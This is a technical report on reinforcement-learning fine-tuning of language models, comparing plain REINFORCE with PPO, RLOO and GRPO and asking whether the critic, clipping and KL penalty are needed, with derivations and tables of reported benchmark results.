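# Training language models with plain REINFORCE: the case for and against removing the critic, the KL penalty and clipping

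## How policy-gradient training works and what the three safeguards do

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. In each round of training, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. The method became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. Developers now also use reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and tasks that involve tools, where a program can often check the result.

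The basic update rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Early RLHF work mostly used a more elaborate successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). As applied to language models, PPO adds three safeguards to the basic rule: a critic, which is another network that predicts the reward from a partial response; clipping, which limits how far one batch of data can move the model; and a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Researchers disagree about how many of these a language model needs, given that it starts from extensive pretraining rather than random weights. Each safeguard can be removed without removing the others, and a result about removing one is weak evidence about removing the other two.

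### Rewards and the REINFORCE gradient

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the next token or over the whole response. In this report, x is the prompt, y is a response, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces y given x, and R(y) is the reward for y.

The reward usually arrives once, after the last token. Such a reward is sparse if it is also rarely positive, as when the model gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise on problems it seldom solves. A reward is verifiable if a check, such as matching the answer against a key or running unit tests, computes it without a learned reward model. Verifiable rewards are often sparse, but not on easy problems. A reward model's score also comes only at the end, but it usually differs a little between any two responses, so even when every response in a batch is poor, the scores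 give some information about which are better.

The aim of training is to maximize the expected reward, J = Σ π(y | x) R(y), with the sum running over all possible responses. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x).

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible responses. The chain rule offers a way out: ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself generates:

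∇J = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

In REINFORCE, the trainer samples a response, computes the gradient of each token's log-probability, and multiplies all of these gradients by the same reward. This works token by token because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the longer derivation for tasks in which an environment responds between the model's actions. The resulting gradient has the same form, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the model's weights and drop out.

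The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose that every response to a prompt earns either 10 or 11. REINFORCE then pushes hard to raise the probability of whatever the policy happened to sample, good or bad, and only over many samples do the pushes cancel to leave the small preference for 11. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a reference value for the reward, and to multiply by R(y) − b. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

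E[ b ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires only that b not depend on the response being judged, so b may depend on the prompt. The difference R(y) − b, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than the baseline. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses the running average of all past rewards as the simplest baseline for language models. This average needs no extra network or samples, but it doesn't account for how hard each prompt is.

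### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

PPO gets its baseline from the critic. Given sₜ, the prompt together with the tokens written before position t, the critic outputs V(sₜ), a prediction of the reward that the finished response will receive. It is trained to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns. The critic therefore gives each token its own baseline, whereas REINFORCE uses one baseline for the whole response.

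A critic also makes it possible to judge a token before the outcome is known, by asking whether the prediction rose or fell after that token. This is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, since the judgement no longer depends on everything that happened later, but any error in the critic now enters the gradient. The usual way to mix the two sources of information is a formula called generalized advantage estimation. Earlier researchers had already proposed it; Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave it a more general analysis and used it to train simulated robots to run and to stand up. The formula starts from the one-step surprise

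δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and defines the advantage as a weighted sum of the surprises from that step onward:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and lowering either one reduces noise but increases bias. A γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, because it shrinks delayed rewards so that effects much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. Lowering λ introduces bias only where the critic is wrong. Language-model training nearly always sets γ = 1, since the score applies to the whole response and there is no reason to discount its early tokens. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ.

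With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the sum telescopes. Each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the first:

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ).

This is the full return minus a learned baseline for each position, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. A bad critic then makes the gradient estimate noisier but cannot bias it.

For example, suppose a response has three tokens and the critic predicts 0.25 before the first, 0.25 before the second and 0.9 before the third. The answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, so the surprises are 0, 0.65 and 0.1. With λ = 0, the advantages equal these surprises, so the second token gets nearly all the credit. With λ = 1, the advantages are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.1, so the first token shares the credit even though the critic's prediction did not change after it. The λ = 0 advantages are better if the critic's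 predictions are accurate, but if the jump to 0.9 was an error, they credit the second token because of that error.

The choice of λ matters more for longer responses. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that the weight of the final surprise, the only one that contains the actual reward, shrinks as λ raised to the number of remaining tokens. At λ = 0.95 with 100 tokens remaining, that weight is about 0.006, so the training signal for the early part of a long response comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

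### Clipping

REINFORCE assumes that the responses came from the current policy. After one update this is no longer true, and strictly the trainer should throw the batch away and generate a new one. Generation is expensive, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. To correct for the mismatch it weights each token by the policy ratio,

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ),

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the updates accumulate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same data without further restraint often changed the policy destructively. Their objective for each token is

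min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2.

The minimum makes clipping one-sided. If a token's advantage is positive and its ratio has passed 1.2, the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. For example, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 stops contributing gradient once its probability passes 0.12. The same happens if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for instance because updates on other tokens lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage, the gradient remains and can correct this.

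The original evidence for clipping came from simulated robot control. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on seven tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Runs with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Runs with no clipping, and nothing in its place, averaged −0.39 because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task. This is a large effect, but the networks started from random weights and took many updates per batch. The case for dropping the safeguards rests partly on how little this resembles tuning a pretrained model.

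With only one update per batch, clipping does nothing. The ratio ρₜ is exactly 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so the gradient of ρₜ Aₜ equals Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ), the REINFORCE gradient. A paper can therefore report training with PPO when clipping never took effect. In practice, small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains can move the ratio slightly off 1.

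### The KL penalty

The third safeguard involves a different comparison model. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen or occasionally refreshed copy of the policy, usually from the start of reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

averaged over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence, which also changes which policy counts as optimal. In RLHF the purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model by writing text that scores well and reads badly.

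There are two places to put the penalty. PPO for language models subtracts it from the reward at each token:

rₜ = (reward, if t is the last token) − β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ).

The penalty then enters the advantage like any other reward, and the critic learns to predict the return after the deduction. The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and add the penalty to the loss as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, does this to keep the advantage calculation simple. For each token it computes u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) / π(yₜ | sₜ). This quantity is never negative, and its average over tokens sampled from the current policy equals the KL divergence.

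The two placements of the KL penalty produce different gradients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that when the tokens come from an older policy, GRPO's KL term lacks a factor of the policy ratio, so its gradient is generally not that of the intended penalty. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call GRPO's form an unstable approximation and prefer half the squared log-ratio. The same β in two papers therefore may not pull the policy equally strongly towards the reference model.

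### Two ways of staying close

Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy near an earlier version of itself, so readers often confuse them, but the earlier versions are different. Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from the version that generated the current batch, which changes with every batch. The KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model, which stays fixed.

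If a token has a probability of 0.001 in the reference model and keeps earning a positive advantage, clipping with ε = 0.2 lets one batch raise the probability to about 0.0012, and the next batch starts from there. After twenty batches the probability is about 0.038, thirty-eight times the original, even though every update stayed within the clipping limit. The KL penalty grows throughout, and if it is placed in the reward with β = 0.04, by this point it deducts about 0.15 each time the policy uses that token, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

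Clipping and the KL penalty can work against each other. If training has lowered a token's probability from 0.10 in the reference model to 0.05, a batch that favours the token will raise it again. Clipping stops the increase at 0.06, while the KL penalty encourages it to continue toward 0.10.

"KL penalty" can refer to two different things. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in the 2017 paper, but they measured it from π_old and offered it mainly as an alternative to clipping. It scored between 0.62 and 0.74 on the robot tasks, but those scores don't show whether a language model needs a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

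### RLOO and GRPO: a baseline without a critic

A trainer who samples several responses to the same prompt can use them to judge one another. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied this idea to a model that predicts solutions to the travelling salesman problem, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). With k responses to a prompt, the advantage of response i is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

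Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1).

Leaving out the response's own reward satisfies the condition on baselines, so the gradient remains unbiased.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole group of G responses:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std.

Every token of response i receives this advantage, which then enters PPO's clipped objective. The full GRPO objective is

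(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β (uᵢₜ − log uᵢₜ − 1) },

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. As a replacement for the critic, either formula leaves the other two safeguards open. *OR Else* (2026), which tests a substitute for clipping, makes the same separation between the advantage estimate and the policy loss. A trainer could clip an RLOO advantage, or use GRPO's advantage in an unclipped REINFORCE update.

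Suppose a model gives four responses to one prompt, and the one correct response earns 1 while the others earn 0. RLOO's baseline for each response is the average reward of the other three. The correct response therefore has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each wrong response has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. GRPO uses the mean of all four rewards, which is 0.25, and their standard deviation, which is 0.433 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by four and 0.5 if it is divided by three. Lambert's sample code uses the default in the PyTorch software library, which divides by three.

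| | Reward | REINFORCE, no baseline | RLOO | GRPO, std 0.433 | GRPO, std 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| Each wrong response | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.5 |

Without a baseline, the wrong responses have no effect. RLOO and GRPO both push their probability down, and within this group the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor. If GRPO skipped the division by the standard deviation, its advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of RLOO's.

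Dividing by the standard deviation matters when prompts differ in difficulty. With one success among 64 responses, RLOO gives the correct response an advantage of 1, while GRPO gives it 7.9 (using a divisor of 64 in the standard deviation). GRPO therefore puts extra weight on rare successes, and equally on rare failures. Hu and colleagues object that the division biases the estimate, because the standard deviation depends on the reward it rescales, and that advantages explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. They are right about the bias, but "explode" is too strong, because an advantage can't exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G responses, or 1.73 in a group of four. However, when a reward model's scores are nearly equal, a meaningless difference of 0.001 can affect the advantages as much as the difference between right and wrong.

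If all four responses fail, RLOO and GRPO both give them an advantage of zero, so the task reward contributes no gradient for that prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that in GRPO, the only remaining gradient comes from the KL term. If the KL penalty is part of the reward instead, the four failures differ only in their penalties, so RLOO ranks them by closeness to the reference model. When rewards are sparse, all four responses may fail on most prompts early in training.

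*DeepSeekMath* removed only the critic. It kept a KL penalty with β = 0.04 and the clipped objective, but the clipping had practically no effect because the model was updated only once per batch. The run therefore relied on the group baseline and the KL penalty. It sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

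### What each method keeps

| Method | Critic | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for language models | yes | yes | in the reward |
| GRPO, as first published | no | yes | in the loss |
| RLOO, as used by Ahmadian and colleagues | no | no | in the reward |
| Plain REINFORCE | no | no | no |

These are the standard forms, but implementations with the same name can differ. Ahmadian and colleagues keep the KL penalty in the method they call REINFORCE, while Lambert observes that many projects that train reasoning models turn the penalty off, whether or not they use GRPO.

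The choice also determines how many networks must fit in memory. Standard RLHF with PPO loads up to four: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three because it leaves out the reward model. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it needs more memory than either of the two frozen networks because training it requires storing gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. RLOO and GRPO remove the critic but generate several responses per prompt. A verifiable reward replaces the reward model, and setting β to zero removes the need for the reference model. With all three gone, only the policy remains, plus a second copy of it in systems that generate text on separate machines. Removing clipping does not eliminate another network, because the trainer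 stores π_old's log-probabilities for each batch instead of keeping π_old in memory.

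## The case that a pretrained model does not need the safeguards

A policy that starts from random weights, as in Schulman and colleagues' robot tests, fails at nearly everything at first. Its rewards vary widely between attempts, and one oversized update can ruin it before it has learned anything. Researchers who favour simpler training accept that a critic and clipping are worth using under those conditions, but argue that a pretrained language model starts out so much more capable that these problems rarely arise.

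### Why the starting point matters

Ahmadian and colleagues made this argument for RLHF in 2024, and the later simplification studies build on it. Earlier attempts to train text generators with REINFORCE had often failed, and researchers blamed the number of possible actions, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 choices at every step. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those attempts began from random or weakly trained models. They measured the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on dialogues. After the first token of a response, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step and the top 16 had more than 90%, so the model was effectively choosing among a small number of tokens.

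A short calculation shows how much this helps with noise. For a sampled token y, take the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. It is 1 − π(y) for the sampled token and −π(v) for every other token v. Averaged over sampled tokens, its squared length is

1 − Σ π(v)².

The noise per token is almost exactly 1 for a policy that picks uniformly among 32,000 tokens. It is at most 0.64 if one token holds 60% of the probability, and at most 0.02 if one token holds 99%. At the 60% figure, the guaranteed reduction is only about a third. The larger benefit is probably that nearly every sample from a pretrained model is a sensible attempt at the task. A randomly initialized model would produce gibberish, and comparing one string of gibberish with another would give no useful signal, whatever the baseline.

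The environment is also simpler. A robot's next state depends on physics and chance, whereas a language model's next state is the old text plus the token it just chose. Since the reward in RLHF scores only the finished text, Ahmadian and colleagues treat the entire response as a single action, which turns the task into what theorists call a bandit problem: one prompt, one choice, one reward. On this view a critic that predicts the reward from half a response solves a problem that nobody needs solved. (A critic can still help to locate the good and bad steps, which matters more over long tasks.)

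Fine-tuning also uses small learning rates, typically around one millionth, so the policy being updated stays close to the one that generated the batch. If the noise is low and the steps are small, there is little benefit in accepting a critic's bias or clipping the objective.

### The first test, with a learned reward model

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts and on answering as a helpful dialogue assistant. They used Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and Llama-7B for dialogue only.

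"Back to Basics" first varies λ, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. On Llama, it tests values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and each lower value gave a lower reward during training. The best setting, λ = 1, still uses the critic as a baseline, so the result is evidence against relying on the critic's intermediate predictions but doesn't show that the critic is useless.

They then switched clipping off, and the reward rose slightly. Across their runs, clipping had affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average. But they took only two gradient steps per batch, and clipping can't affect the first, so it had few chances to change the loss.

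The final comparison used win rates. GPT-4 judged how often each model's response was better than a reference response from the dataset:

| Method | Critic | Clipping | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | as a baseline only | no | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | no | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
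| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | no | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | no | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The paper's main claim is that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3%. "REINFORCE" here means vanilla policy gradient, which still trains a critic, and its win rates are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points higher than PPO's. Comparing the second row with the third is a cleaner test of removing the critic. No win rate falls between them, and the Llama model's rises by three points.

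The 20-point gap may exaggerate how much PPO's extra parts hurt performance. PPO's answers on that task averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four responses, and GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful answer. Shrinking to one short sentence suggests that the PPO run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap. The lead of about three points on summaries is a safer estimate of the harm from PPO's extra parts.

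None of these runs removed the KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial with a learned reward model, and they set its coefficient β to 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue. Their paper supports dropping the critic and clipping but keeping the KL penalty, although it is often cited as a case for plain REINFORCE.

### Taking GRPO apart under verifiable rewards

With a verifiable reward, there is no reward model to exploit. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO and removes one part at a time. Its main variant, REINFORCE with Group Relative Advantage (RGRA), drops the policy ratio and clipping but keeps GRPO's normalized group advantage and a light KL penalty (β = 0.005).

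They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, sampling eight responses of up to 512 tokens for each problem. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. These matrices had about 10% as many parameters as the full weights. A correct answer earned 1 point and correct formatting earned 0.1.

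One variant set every negative advantage in GRPO to zero, so that the model learned only from its better responses. Another, RAFT, is a form of rejection sampling: generate several responses, keep the best and fine-tune on it as if a person had written it. A third applied REINFORCE to the raw reward with no baseline. Average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
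|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE, raw reward | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

RGRA's average over the five benchmarks was higher than GRPO's by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 points. One of the benchmarks, AMC23, has only 40 questions, so one more correct answer there raises the average by half a point. Over all 27 comparisons, which include Chinese mathematics and general science, RGRA won 17, lost 9 and tied 1. Its larger gains were on the Qwen models, up to five points in science. On Llama, it trailed GRPO by 3.5 points in Chinese mathematics and 2.4 in science, and scored slightly below the untrained model in both.

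Carrino and colleagues do not report how many updates GRPO made per batch. If it made only one, the two methods had the same gradient, and any difference in their results is due to chance. Either way, the reasonable conclusion is that clipping made no detectable difference to the small Qwen models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning recommend contradictory techniques, so they tested the common ones separately in a single codebase, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. All runs used PPO's clipped loss with no critic and a KL coefficient of zero. For base models, which have only been pretrained, they settled on a combination of two techniques, which they called Lite PPO.

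The first technique subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so rare successes and rare failures no longer dominate the update. In the earlier example of one success among 64 responses, the correct response's advantage falls from 7.9 to about 2 if half the answers in the batch are correct.

Lite PPO's second technique is to give every token in the batch equal weight. GRPO instead averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token response.

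Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that widens the upper clipping bound, discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and handles overlong responses specially. On the 4-billion-parameter base model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. The recipe is specific to base models. On instruction-tuned models, weighting tokens equally was mostly worse than GRPO's averaging, and further training added only about two points. Lite PPO also still uses clipping, although it affected only about 0.3% of tokens on the base models.

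*GPG* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Policy Gradient, the closest of these methods to plain REINFORCE. It removes the critic, the reference model, the KL penalty and PPO's surrogate loss, and the paper reports that it consistently beats GRPO on text and multimodal tasks. Because the method removes all four at once, we can't tell from this result which removals helped, or whether one did harm that another offset.

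### The baseline and the negative examples

Carrino and colleagues also conclude from their table that the group advantage and negative feedback are both essential. In the 0.5B model, positive-only GRPO and RAFT both collapsed into minimal answers within 20 steps. Raw-reward REINFORCE became unstable even in the 1.5B model.

These are largely the same lesson. Their rewards are never negative, so REINFORCE without a baseline never pushes down the probability of a sampled answer. It even pushes up the probability of a wrong answer in the right format, which earns a reward of 0.1. With such rewards, a baseline is needed to make a wrong answer a negative example.

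Let p be the probability that the model solves a given problem. Training only on correct responses maximizes p, which is the same objective as minimizing 1 − p by training only on wrong responses, so the two have the same expected gradient. With rewards of 1 and 0, positive-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0 and negative-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1, and a baseline never changes the expected gradient. Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to a fixed baseline of 0.5, up to a factor of two.

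What differs is the noise. If the gradient of the log-probability is about equally large for right and wrong responses, the noise is proportional to the average of (R − b)²:

| Chance of success p | b = 0, positives only | b = 1, negatives only | b = 0.5, rewards of ±1 | b = p, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

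Using the average reward as the baseline is never worse than the alternatives, which is a good reason to keep it in so many simplified methods. Training only on negatively rewarded samples works almost as well on easy problems but very badly on hard ones.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran the experiment. The objective they analyse is a bare one with rewards of +1 and −1 and no critic, clipping or KL penalty, and they trained on only the correct or only the wrong responses. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH benchmark were:

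| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 |

A model that never trained on a correct answer scored within a point of PPO and remained as able as before to solve problems given many attempts. Training only on correct answers lowered the score at 256 attempts by nearly six points, which means the model no longer solved some problems it used to solve occasionally.

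The logit gradient explains the loss of variety. Suppose the model is choosing between tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it samples A and the answer is right, the update changes the three logits in the proportions +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. B becomes less likely even if it would also have led to a right answer. On average, samples of B would undo this, but in a finite run whichever token gets ahead tends to stay ahead. If A leads to a wrong answer, the signs reverse and most of the increase goes to B, the model's second choice. In the formulas of Zhu and colleagues, all three changes are also multiplied by the probability of the sampled token, which doesn't affect their proportions. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, negative-only training makes no further updates on that problem.

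By the same formula, punishing A raises the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current value, so a token at 0.0001 gains almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that negative training refines what the model already knows and does not introduce new behaviours, and they recommend their approach for models with a strong prior, such as Qwen. Their preferred version gives correct responses a tenth of their usual weight. It solved 76.6% of problems in one attempt, the same as PPO, and 96.7% within 256 attempts.

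Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, seem at first to show the opposite. They compared rejection sampling with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO on a large set of mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt and rewards of +1 and −1. What they call Reinforce has no critic and subtracts no baseline, but it keeps the policy ratio and clipping. Their loss functions contain no KL term. RAFT++ is their name for RAFT with the ratio and clipping added. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was:

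| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforce | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 29.4 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 27.0 |

In this study, positive-only training performs nearly as well as GRPO, and on Llama it beats the version of REINFORCE that uses wrong answers. RAFT++ even learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Then its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, settled at a low level, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Zhu and colleagues also found that training on positive examples reduces variety, but the two studies differ on how much this hurts performance by the end of training.

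Xiong and colleagues traced Reinforce's weakness on Llama to prompts on which all four responses were wrong. Removing those prompts gave the largest improvement of any change they tried, while removing prompts with four correct responses did little. They conclude that GRPO helps mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation hardly matters.

The table of noise levels fits the Llama result reasonably well. A model that starts at 14% fails often, and with rewards of ±1, a group of four wrong answers makes each of them less likely without showing the model a correct one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, already solved 63% of MATH when Zhu and colleagues began penalizing its mistakes. But neither noise nor all-wrong groups can explain one of Xiong's own ablations. Subtracting the group's mean reward also removes the updates from all-wrong groups and should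 reduce noise, yet in those runs it increased the drift from the starting model without raising the reward. Nobody has fully explained why some wrong answers help training and others hurt it. The quality of the mistake may matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write plausible wrong answers.

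Xiong and colleagues also contradict Ahmadian and colleagues on clipping. RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT when they kept its policy ratio but removed clipping. They suspect that clipping is rare but acts on the updates that would do the most damage.

### How far these results carry

The studies removed different things, and the methods they recommend still differ in what they keep:

| Recommended method | Critic | Clipping | KL penalty | Source of negative examples |
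|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (Ahmadian and colleagues) | no | no | yes | average of the other responses |
| RGRA (Carrino and colleagues) | no | no | yes, β = 0.005 | group average |
| Lite PPO (Liu and colleagues) | no | yes | no | group average |
| Reinforce with all-right and all-wrong prompts removed (Xiong and colleagues) | no | yes | none in the loss | reward of −1 |
| Group Policy Gradient (Chu and colleagues) | no | no | no | comparison within the group |

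The five methods are alike only in omitting the critic and lowering the probability of some responses. Rejection sampling shows that a good model can learn without negative examples, but it performed worse than GRPO on every model in both studies that compared them. Only Group Policy Gradient removes all three safeguards, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the KL penalty by training the same model with and without it.

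The evidence that removing clipping is harmless under verifiable rewards comes mainly from models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, trained with LoRA on easy problems. LoRA limits how the weights can change, so clipping might matter more in full fine-tuning. Larger models might need it less if better pretraining concentrates their probabilities further. Carrino and colleagues lacked the hardware to test these possibilities.

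Response length is a more serious gap. Because every token shares one advantage, noise builds up as responses get longer. Ahmadian and colleagues argued for treating a response as one action, based on answers of about 60 tokens. Liu and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens and still trained an 8-billion-parameter model without a critic. This extends the case to much longer responses, but not to agents that work for hours.

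The model family also matters. In Xiong's experiments, replacing GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that has no group baseline lowered the Qwen model's score by one point and the Llama model's by six. In Carrino's, RGRA matched or beat GRPO on average with both Qwen models but fell behind on two of three benchmark groups with Llama. Liu and colleagues, who trained only Qwen models, warn that their conclusions may not hold for other families. If strong initialization makes the safeguards unnecessary, we should expect this pattern, because Qwen's mathematical pretraining is unusually strong. We should also expect a result obtained on Qwen to be weak evidence about a task for which the model's pretraining was poor.

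## The argument that a KL penalty slows learning when rewards are sparse

A sparse reward may depend on a strategy that the reference model almost never uses. Training then has to make improbable responses common, and a KL penalty discourages that change. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reference model does little harm if the best policy is close to it, but becomes an obstacle if the best policy is far away. They also warn that an unconstrained policy can drift into incoherent text when rewards are sparse and the number of possible responses is huge, and they don't conclude that everyone should drop the penalty.

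The KL penalty could lower the success rate that training finally reaches, or it could lengthen the time needed to get there. When the two effects are separated in a small model, the penalty does much more to lower the final success rate than to delay reaching it.

### The best policy under a penalty

Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

To find the best policy, define a new distribution

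π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in J, the π_ref terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So the unique optimum is π\*, the reference distribution with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

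Z drops out when we compare two responses a and b:

log[ π\*(a)/π\*(b) ] = log[ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the log of the probability ratio between any two responses differs by at most 1/β between the optimal policy and the reference model. Scaling the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged, so a reward of 10 with β = 1 gives the same optimum as a reward of 1 with β = 0.1.

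### A ceiling on one rare strategy

Now sort all responses into successes, which earn 1, and failures, which earn 0. Let p₀ be the reference model's success rate. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and at the optimum they are

p\*/(1 − p\*) = e^(1/β) · p₀/(1 − p₀).

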